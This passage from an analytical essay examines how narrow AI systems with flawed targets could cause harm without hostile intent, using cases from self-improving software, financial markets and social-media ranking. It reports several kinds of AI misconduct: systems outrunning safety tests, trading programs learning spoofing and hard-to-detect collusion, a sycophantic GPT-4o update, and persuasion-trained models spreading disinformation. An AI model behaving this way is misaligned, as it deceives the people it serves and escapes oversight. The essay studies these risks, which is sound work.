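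A system that is good only at optimising software may avoid the dilemma, because it could use that skill to redesign itself while staying narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because computers can automatically check many results in programming and mathematics. They add that it could spill over into broader abilities, for instance if the system discovered a much more efficient way to learn. The system would then stop being narrow while it was still improving itself.

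Companies often use a general system to improve a narrow one. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to make its routing 10.4% more efficient, according to daily.dev. The routing software does not need to understand or redesign anything. Staff who decide when to install each new version can test it first. If the company automates that decision too, the two systems together form a self-improving loop, although neither would alone.

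I find the version with a fixed learning procedure the most defensible because it keeps the claim that narrow ability can be dangerous. However, self-improvement then becomes a supporting premise, since it makes other dangers worse without creating a runaway process of its own.

### Tests that fit the previous version

Even limited self-improvement can make a safeguard stop working. When the power company's scheduling system moved one crew-hour a week from maintenance to new connections, monthly reviews were enough to catch it near the best split of 50 hours each. Suppose the system now gets better at finding hours to move, and the number it moves doubles every month. Starting from 20 hours of connections, it moves 4 hours in the first month, then 8, then 16. At the third review, connections get 48 hours and maintenance gets 52, which is almost ideal, and every review so far has shown an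 improvement. In the fourth month the system moves 32 hours, leaving only 20 for maintenance and wiping out the entire gain. The target and the review schedule are the same as before, but the system now moves too many hours in a month for a monthly review to catch it in time.

Tests have the same weakness. If a safety evaluation takes six weeks and the system produces a new version every week, the results describe a version six generations old. The results may still apply if the changes were small, but one large gain in ability can let the system find a way of raising the score that earlier versions could not. Cunningham and colleagues list this problem among the effects of an acceleration, because sudden increases in ability leave less time to put safeguards in place.

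Some systems change while they are in use, leaving no gap between versions for testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Its tools might therefore differ from those an inspector approved earlier the same day.

Developers can also use AI to speed up the checking. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is useful, but a reviewer based on the same model as the system that wrote the code may miss the same kinds of errors.

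A more reliable remedy is to separate improvement from use. The owner lets the system improve in isolation, freezes one version, tests it and connects only that version to anything important. This works well for a program like AlphaZero, whose owner loses little by waiting. The delay does more harm when the environment keeps changing, because the frozen system becomes outdated. A bank that freezes its trading model for six weeks of tests will be trading on old patterns against competitors that kept updating their models.

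## Financial markets

Competition gives trading firms a reason to use systems that learn continuously. Finance also fits most of the argument's other premises. Profit is a single measurable target, orders take effect in milliseconds, and the rest of the economy relies on markets and banks to move its money. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets.

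Autonomous AI agents have a much smaller role so far. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used them for lower-risk work such as research. Much of the evidence about agents therefore comes from simulations, while the evidence about simpler trading programs includes a real crash.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated jointly. Their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* traces the crash to a mutual fund company that began selling $4.1 billion of futures at 2:32 p.m.

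The fund already owned shares and wanted protection in case they lost value. It sold 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders had been nervous all day about government debt in Europe, and the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. A large sale would therefore move the price more than usual.

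The fund placed its orders through an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the fund had combined manual orders with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold positions for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000 of them. Their heavy buying and selling also raised the total volume, which made the fund's algorithm sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop.

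A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose other traders would exchange V contracts a minute without the fund, and each contract the fund sells leads them to make m further trades within the minute. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

s′ = 0.09[V + (1 + m)s]

Let V be 10,000. If m is 0, sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute, and if m is 5, they settle at about 1,960. But if m is more than about 10, every contract sold causes more than one further sale, and the rate keeps rising. With m at 12, the algorithm sells 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,953 in the second and 3,185 in the third. An algorithm that looks safe in a calm market can therefore become dangerous when other programs trade more, even though nobody has changed its settings.

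The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Engineers call a link like this tight coupling, because it leaves little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

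At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic circuit breaker stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers came back during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose. The fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

Meanwhile a second crisis had begun in individual shares. The sudden fall had tripped limits in many firms' own trading systems, which paused so that staff could check what was happening. Staff did not know whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, or whether some catastrophe had occurred that they had not heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some orders could then be matched only with stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that dealers post to meet a duty to quote but do not expect anyone to accept. As a result, a few shares traded at a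 penny and others at $100,000.

Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The main indices closed roughly 3% below the previous day's close, a smaller loss than just before the sudden fall. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

The fund's algorithm was not AI and learned nothing, but its target had the flaw the argument describes. It used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and the proxy failed when programs were passing the same contracts back and forth. The crash is a less certain example of harm without hostile intent, because in 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. The CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010),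 a statement by a CFTC commissioner, had said that "there was no one culprit".

### Programs that learn to collude

Sarao decided to mislead other traders, but a program that learns by trial and error might come to exploit them without anyone deciding that it should. Much of the research on this possibility uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each action is worth in each situation, and adjusts it after every attempt:

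new Q = old Q + α(result − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how much each result changes the estimate. In the full method, the result includes the value of the situation the program ends up in, so the program can learn that an action with a good immediate payoff reduces later payoffs.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again, so undercutting was unprofitable.

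The same logic works for market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell a share at any time and earn the spread between the two prices. Suppose two of them can each quote a wide or a narrow spread, with these profits per round:

| First firm's spread | Second firm's spread | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow | Wide | 15 | 0 |
| Wide | Narrow | 0 | 15 |
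| Narrow | Narrow | 4 | 4 |

In a single round, each firm does better with a narrow spread whatever the other does, so both earn 4 and their customers get a good price. In repeated rounds, a firm that undercuts earns an extra 5 once. If its rival responds with one round of narrow spreads, the firm then earns 4 instead of 10, a loss of 6. Let d be the value the firm places on a unit of profit in the next round, relative to one now. Undercutting is unprofitable when 6d is greater than 5, which means d is above about 0.83. When programs trade many times a second, the next round comes so soon that d is close to 1, and wide spreads are easy to sustain.

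*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found similar behaviour among simulated traders. The trading programs had private information about an asset and used reinforcement learning to decide how aggressively to trade on it. They learned to hold back, which kept their profits above the competitive level and left prices less informative for everyone else. Sometimes they enforced this restraint by retaliating when the price showed that another program had traded too hard. In other conditions they held back because they shared a bias. A few unlucky losses led each of them to abandon aggressive trading, and they never tried it enough again to learn that it was profitable.

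These results come from simulations, in which a program may practise against the same opponents for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Real markets change faster than that, and a newcomer can undercut firms whose spreads are too wide. If collusion did take hold, it would raise costs for everyone who trades with the colluding firms. This harm could last for years because no visible accident would expose it, but wide spreads do not stop people from trading or banks from lending.

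### Manipulation nobody asked for

Programs that learn to move prices could be more dangerous than programs that learn to share profits. Spoofing is one way to move prices. A trader who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders that he plans to cancel. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to fall and sell to him at a lower price. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a trading program into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit, and it discovered spoofing by itself. Byrd then trained it to avoid order patterns that looked like spoofing, and it still made money, though less than before.

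The program had no hostile intent in the sense used here. It stored numbers for the profit that followed each action and had no representation of anyone on the other side of the trade. It therefore fits the argument better than the agents that deliberately broke into Hugging Face's servers. A language model that manipulated a market after reasoning about how to fool other traders would be much more like those agents.

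Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, gave a speech in May 2024 titled *Monsters in the deep?* He warned that "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous programs that their owners only partly understand, could have incentives that conflict with the public good. In one of his examples, as summarised by the law firm Ashurst, such an agent might learn that unstable markets offer outsized profits and so have an incentive to make shocks worse. The agent's target is flawed because it counts trading profits but leaves out market stability. The FPC later took up the idea, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

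Hall suggested testing agents in simulated markets with many other agents, limiting their risks and losses, and training them to respect rules or a "constitution". Testing with other agents matters because a program that behaves well alone may collude when it meets others. Loss limits would do little against manipulation, because a program that manipulates successfully makes a profit and never reaches the limit.

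### Laws that ask about intent

US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In Sarao's case, prosecutors could point out that he had modified trading software to place and cancel orders rapidly, and that on the day of the crash his program replaced or modified its orders about 19,000 times. If a firm's program learned to spoof, prosecutors would find no such modification. The firm's staff would have asked for profit, and Arthur Samuel, who held that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, would presumably have said that they intended only to make a profit.

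Price-fixing law has the same difficulty with collusion. US antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and programs can learn to match each other's spreads without one. A court could infer intent if staff noticed the pattern and left the program running, which gives firms some reason not to look closely.

Lawmakers can avoid the problem of proving intent by judging conduct by its effects. The European Union's civil rules on market manipulation already cover orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals, so a regulator need not always prove what anyone meant. Such rules are difficult to apply because honest traders also cancel orders constantly when prices change, and a regulator has to tell this apart from manipulation.

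Another option is to hold managers responsible for what a trading program does, regardless of what it learned. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports Hall's warning that heads of trading would be held responsible for what went wrong. This gives them a reason to test their systems, but only if someone can detect the abuse. Kitco (2024) reports that Hall also cited research on agents colluding in ways that people would struggle to detect.

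### When every program runs for the exit

Investors can also damage the system by all trying to withdraw their money at once. Anand and colleagues studied this danger in a simulated mutual fund. Several AI agents each held shares and decided independently whether to stay invested or redeem their shares (sell them back to the fund for cash). The researchers varied the economic fundamentals, meaning the underlying strength of the fund's investments.

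The fund fails if its fundamentals are below a certain level, whatever the investors do. Above a second, higher level, it survives even if they all redeem, so none of them has a good reason to leave. Between the two levels, the outcome depends on what investors expect of one another, because each does best by doing what they expect the others to do. Banks face the same problem with depositors.

The researchers ran the experiment with Q-learning agents, which learned from repeated play, and with large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fundamentals were strong. The language models never redeemed when the fundamentals were strong, but at intermediate levels only some redeemed, although they were identical and had the same instructions.

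Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or a cold one. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults, for an average of 1.8. If a program with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with the correct estimate of 1.8 for staying, one default cuts that estimate to 0.9, and redeeming looks better. One successful try at staying would raise the estimate to 1.45, but the program now redeems instead, so the estimate stays at 0.9. Q-learning programs do try actions at random during training, though usually less and less often.

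Unlike collusion, this coordination harms the programs themselves, which would all have earned more by staying in the fund. It is also a clear case of correlated failure, caused by the programs' similar experience. A person who understood the fund could have told them that it was safe, but Q-learning has no way to use such advice. When the researchers gave each investor a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the fundamentals, the language models' beliefs converged and they tended to act alike, while the Q-learning investors did not respond to the signal.

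The experiment shows that the design of an AI system can cause a run that the economic facts do not justify. It does not show how often this would happen in a real fund, where investors use many different methods and managers can suspend redemptions. Its encouraging result for language models is also limited. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, first published in April 2026, fourteen leading models traded in a simulated auction that settled all orders at once at a single price. The paper reports that the models expected recent price movements to continue and traded strongly on that belief, whereas human investors often hold such beliefs without acting on them. A market full of agents that buy because prices have risen could inflate a bubble, although the paper also reports that changing the models' instructions could change their behaviour.

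The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could also shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. When a shock arrives, a bank can stay in the market and help to steady it, or sell its assets and hoard cash. If others are going to sell, the bank that sells first loses least. A committee may take a day to decide, while an AI system could decide almost at once, and other banks' systems would respond to its sales.

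A shorter crisis can be just as severe. A central bank can stop a run by lending to sound banks that have run out of cash, but it first has to find out which banks are sound. If the run ends before officials have met, the loan comes too late, and the public authorities have the same response-time problem that Knight Capital had with its own software. Human depositors can also move faster than officials. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities prepare lending facilities that start automatically.

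### The Bank of England's changing assessment

Officials have become more concerned as they have come to expect wider use of AI agents. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend to the wrong borrowers. But on 15 October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at present from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He also called for constant vigilance (Gerace, 2025, *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*).

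The committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, an accusation the Bank rejected in a letter published in April 2026. Firms were still not using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that risks "are likely to increase, potentially rapidly". *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank was already running simulations to see whether AI agents would follow one another into selling during a crisis.

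Breeden went further on 30 June 2026, saying that relying on a human to approve every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. She asked whether markets would need protections similar to circuit breakers, or kill switches that could stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of writing public goals into the agents' targets. That would address the flaw at its source, but someone would have to measure financial stability well enough to score it, and a trading program might game that score too.

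In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its assessment that month, the FPC examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

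These warnings are about what agents could do as firms adopt them. Breeden's most immediate concern in June was cyberattacks by people using AI, which fall outside the argument because the attackers intend harm.

### Do markets simply recover?

Sceptics can cite past accidents in reply. Prices recovered within half an hour in 2010, Knight Capital bore the losses from its own mistake, and exchanges have circuit breakers. Each point is partly right.

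Prices recovered in 2010 because the companies behind the shares were worth as much at 3:00 as at 2:30. Once people had checked their data, some had the money and confidence to buy. A market whose traders all used similar systems would have fewer such buyers. Hall argued in an interview for the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* that a mix of different trading models would be needed to offset the risk of everyone moving in the same direction.

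A brief crash can also have lasting effects on borrowers if their lenders react before prices recover. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and owes $90 million. A 12% fall cuts the shares to $88 million, less than the debt. If the fall lasts five minutes and the lender checks the price an hour later, the fund survives. If the lender's program checks during those five minutes and sells the shares, the fund goes bankrupt and does not benefit from the recovery.

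The claim that losses fall on the firm at fault fits Knight much better than the Flash Crash. Many of the people who lost money in 2010 were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically when its price falls below a set level. The exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, so someone who sold at 65% below the earlier price got the shares back, but someone who sold at 50% below did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many trades at very low prices were not cancelled. Collusion also costs a firm's customers more than the firm, and investors who stay during a run bear losses caused by those who leave.

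Circuit breakers are the safeguard with the strongest evidence. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the futures market began to recover after a pause of only five seconds. But the breakers designed to stop the whole stock market did not trigger. Regulators responded by adding a breaker for each large company's shares. At first, it stopped trading in a share for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

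Slowing trading on one exchange can also shift the problem to others. When some shares fell too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reports that they kept falling because traders' orders went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. CME Group has an interest in showing that its own safeguard worked better, but the regulators found a related problem: each firm that paused its trading system acted sensibly, but so many paused at once that hardly anyone was left to trade with. On 24 August 2015, with the new circuit breakers in force, the prices of many exchange-traded funds still diverged from the value of the shares they held.

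For these reasons a market-wide switch of the kind Breeden raised makes more sense than many separate ones, though it would also stop everyone with a legitimate need to trade. Circuit breakers work best when prices have moved for no good reason and people need a few minutes to see that. They do less against a run, because halting trade in a bank's shares does not stop its depositors from withdrawing their money. Suspending withdrawals does, but investors who expect a suspension have a reason to withdraw before it starts, and an AI system that had been caught in one could learn to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

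The objection refutes the claim that a fast trading error is itself a catastrophe. It does not rule out that an error could start a longer crisis by bankrupting institutions that others depend on.

### Signs of a lasting crisis

The clearest sign of a lasting crisis would be harm that continued after people had switched off the programs that started it. In 2010, prices began to rise while the fund's algorithm, which had triggered the fall, was still selling. In a lasting crisis, prices would stay down after trading had stopped and people had checked the facts. Banks would fail because of what they owed one another, or a clearing house, which guarantees trades between other firms, might fail. Businesses would then struggle for months to borrow or to pay their staff, whatever had happened to share prices.

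Nobody has shown that an AI trading system can set off such a cascade. The Flash Crash left the banking system intact. The simulations of collusion concern profits, and the mutual fund simulation includes no banks that could fail. A more informative experiment would connect trading agents to realistic balance sheets, let some institutions go bankrupt, and then remove the agents to see whether the failures continued. The result would support the argument only if the simulated central banks could lend as real ones do in a crisis.

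Even a crisis that passed this test might not threaten civilisation. The 2008 financial crisis caused years of unemployment and lost output, but people still had their farms, factories and skills, governments could create money and rescue banks, and recovery did not take generations.

If the financial system lost its records, the damage would be harder to repair, because people would not know who owned what. Firms keep copies, and a trading program normally cannot alter them. Breeden asked in June whether key firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch, or have another institution take over their basic functions. She was concerned about cyberattacks, but the same preparations would shorten the recovery from an accident.

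## Public information and opinion

If AI systems damaged the information people rely on, the harm might outlast a market crash, because nobody can restore a misled population's earlier beliefs the way a bank restores lost records from a copy. The AI systems with the widest influence on that information are recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and articles each user of a platform sees. They are narrow systems, and companies score them mainly on engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, replies and time spent watching.

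A feed that spreads divisive posts only because they attract replies is close to what *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls systemic risk, a threat that no single actor intends. Deliberate propaganda, such as a government flooding a platform with false posts, falls outside the argument because the harm is intended.

### How engagement ranking works

For each post it might show, a recommender predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

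score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. The platform shows the highest-scoring posts first and records what the user does. It then retrains the system on the results, which is a modest form of self-improvement.

Suppose a company ranks posts by their likely responses, with a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a reply. A calm post about a new tax has an 8% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. Another post, which calls the tax's supporters thieves, has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The insulting post ranks first, although nobody at the company decided to promote insults. Fewer people like it, and many of the replies may come from people who object to it.

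Writers then adapt to the ranking. Someone whose insulting post reached far more people than her calm one has a reason to write more insults, which gives the system more of them to choose from. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because replies become a worse sign of interest once writers compete for them. Switching off the ranking would not restore the old feed, because the accounts people follow would already have changed what they write.

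Milli and colleagues measured the first part of this process. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, shown in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much a group varies. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves someone in the middle of the group past about 4% of the others.

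The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). They wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the others overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). In Twitter's internal tests, ranking had kept people on the platform for longer. For political tweets, the company's target therefore differed from what its users said they wanted.

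Ranking a feed by what users say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by that user's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

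*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a 2025 paper, reports a controlled laboratory experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement polarised their audience and led it to consume more ideologically extreme material.

### Do feeds make people easier to predict?

Russell claims that social media algorithms learn to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a system can get more clicks from predictable users, so making users more predictable increases its clicks. He adds that people with extreme political views may be easier to predict.

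Suppose a woman clicks on 10% of posts when her feed is varied, but on only 5% of posts about one political cause. After seeing 1,000 posts about the cause, she becomes devoted to it and clicks on 20% of them. A system that maximises the chance of the next click will never convert her, because she is always more likely to click on a varied post. A system scored on her next 10,000 posts would get 1,000 clicks from a varied feed. Converting her would get it 1,850 clicks, 50 from the first 1,000 posts and 1,800 from the other 9,000. The second system therefore scores higher by changing her views, even though it has no concept of politics.

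Russell's claim therefore depends on how far ahead a platform's system optimises, which outsiders usually cannot see. His article offers no evidence for the claim. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues studied the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), but only with simulated users. Researchers could test the claim on a real platform by randomly assigning people to ranked or unranked feeds and checking whether clicks became easier to predict in the ranked group. Even a positive result would not show whether the system had gained from changing people or had changed them by accident.

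### Experiments on real feeds

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiments, which took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, some users saw a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, political attitudes and affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties) did not change significantly.

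The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes two related experiments on Facebook. One removed reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation, though both were sensitive enough to detect average effects of around 0.03 standard deviations.

The chronological feed had mixed effects, however. On Facebook it cut uncivil posts by 43% but raised content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, according to the researchers' press release in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. Changes like these could offset each other. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research, though the academics had the final say over what they published. Their leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not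 know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, or that people might get political information from too many other sources.

A more targeted experiment did change how people felt. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank X users' feeds without the company's help. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. Of the 1,256 people who finished the ten-day study, 727 were in an experiment that moved flagged posts down the feed and 529 were in one that added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group, and the feeds changed only for the last seven days.

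People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer flagged posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The flagged posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect had gone by the final survey. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but the flagged ones drew no more than moderate political posts did, which counts against the simple story about engagement.

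Two studies published in 2026 lasted longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

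The reason may be a change in whom people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following conservative activists. Posts from accounts a person follows keep arriving after the ranking is turned off. If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiments could have found no effect even though the algorithm had already had one. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also cannot show that the conservative shift was unintended. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

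In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives to the rankings used by Facebook, Reddit and X. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. The experiment included 9,386 users and ran for six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD.

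| Study | Users | Change to the feed | Time with the change | Effect on feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 per platform | Chronological order | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | Fewer hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | More hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
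| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Ranking switched on or off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

The content a ranking promotes seems to matter more than whether a feed is ranked at all. The study by Stray and colleagues also suggests that a platform can rank for a better target without losing much of its users' time. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Users reported slightly worse experiences, so the new rankings also left out something that mattered to them.

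### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a language model writes its own. If a developer trains the model on people's approval, it may learn to tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, as OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

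In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and trained it on newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

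The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

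OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would in future treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was not numerical.

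GPT-4o was a general model, so the episode is evidence about flawed targets, not narrow ability. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that fuelled anger. The trial with users measured approval, as the target did, so it could not expose the fault. Because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, one change to the default model could reach a large share of them within two days.

The evidence on speed is less alarming. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem and decide to restore the old model, and one more day to restore it for everyone. It could do this because the model ran on its own servers and because the flattery was so obvious that people complained. Milder flattery that users enjoyed might have stayed in place for months.

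### Models that compete for an audience

User complaints gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw its update. A company has less reason to hold back from tuning its models to win customers when its rivals are doing the same. Batu El and James Zou studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The title refers to a god often used as a symbol of competition that makes everyone worse off. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, then trained the models on the audience's reactions.

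| Task | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% greater vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. The figures are relative, so the very large rise in disinformation does not necessarily mean that most posts contained it. A more serious limitation is that language models played the audience. Real customers can return a bad product, and real voters hear from the other candidate, so they might punish false claims that the simulated audience rewarded.

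Training an AI system to persuade people can make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and particular prompts made them up to 27% more so. The most effective methods filled the models' answers with factual claims, and where persuasion rose, the accuracy of those claims fell. Nobody had asked the models to make false claims, but the goal of persuading people did not penalise them for doing so.

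Models can also persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint of June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations show a change in what people did as well as in what they said. But the researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and the participants had agreed to talk to them. The results therefore show that AI can persuade people, but not how often a model would change people's minds as a by-product of pursuing some other target.

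### People choose what they read

Perhaps feeds only give people what they would have looked for anyway. In 2020 the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones, and much of that reflects which friends and pages people had chosen. Research reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that many viewers reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although YouTube's recommendations had earlier gained a reputation for leading viewers to extreme videos step by step.

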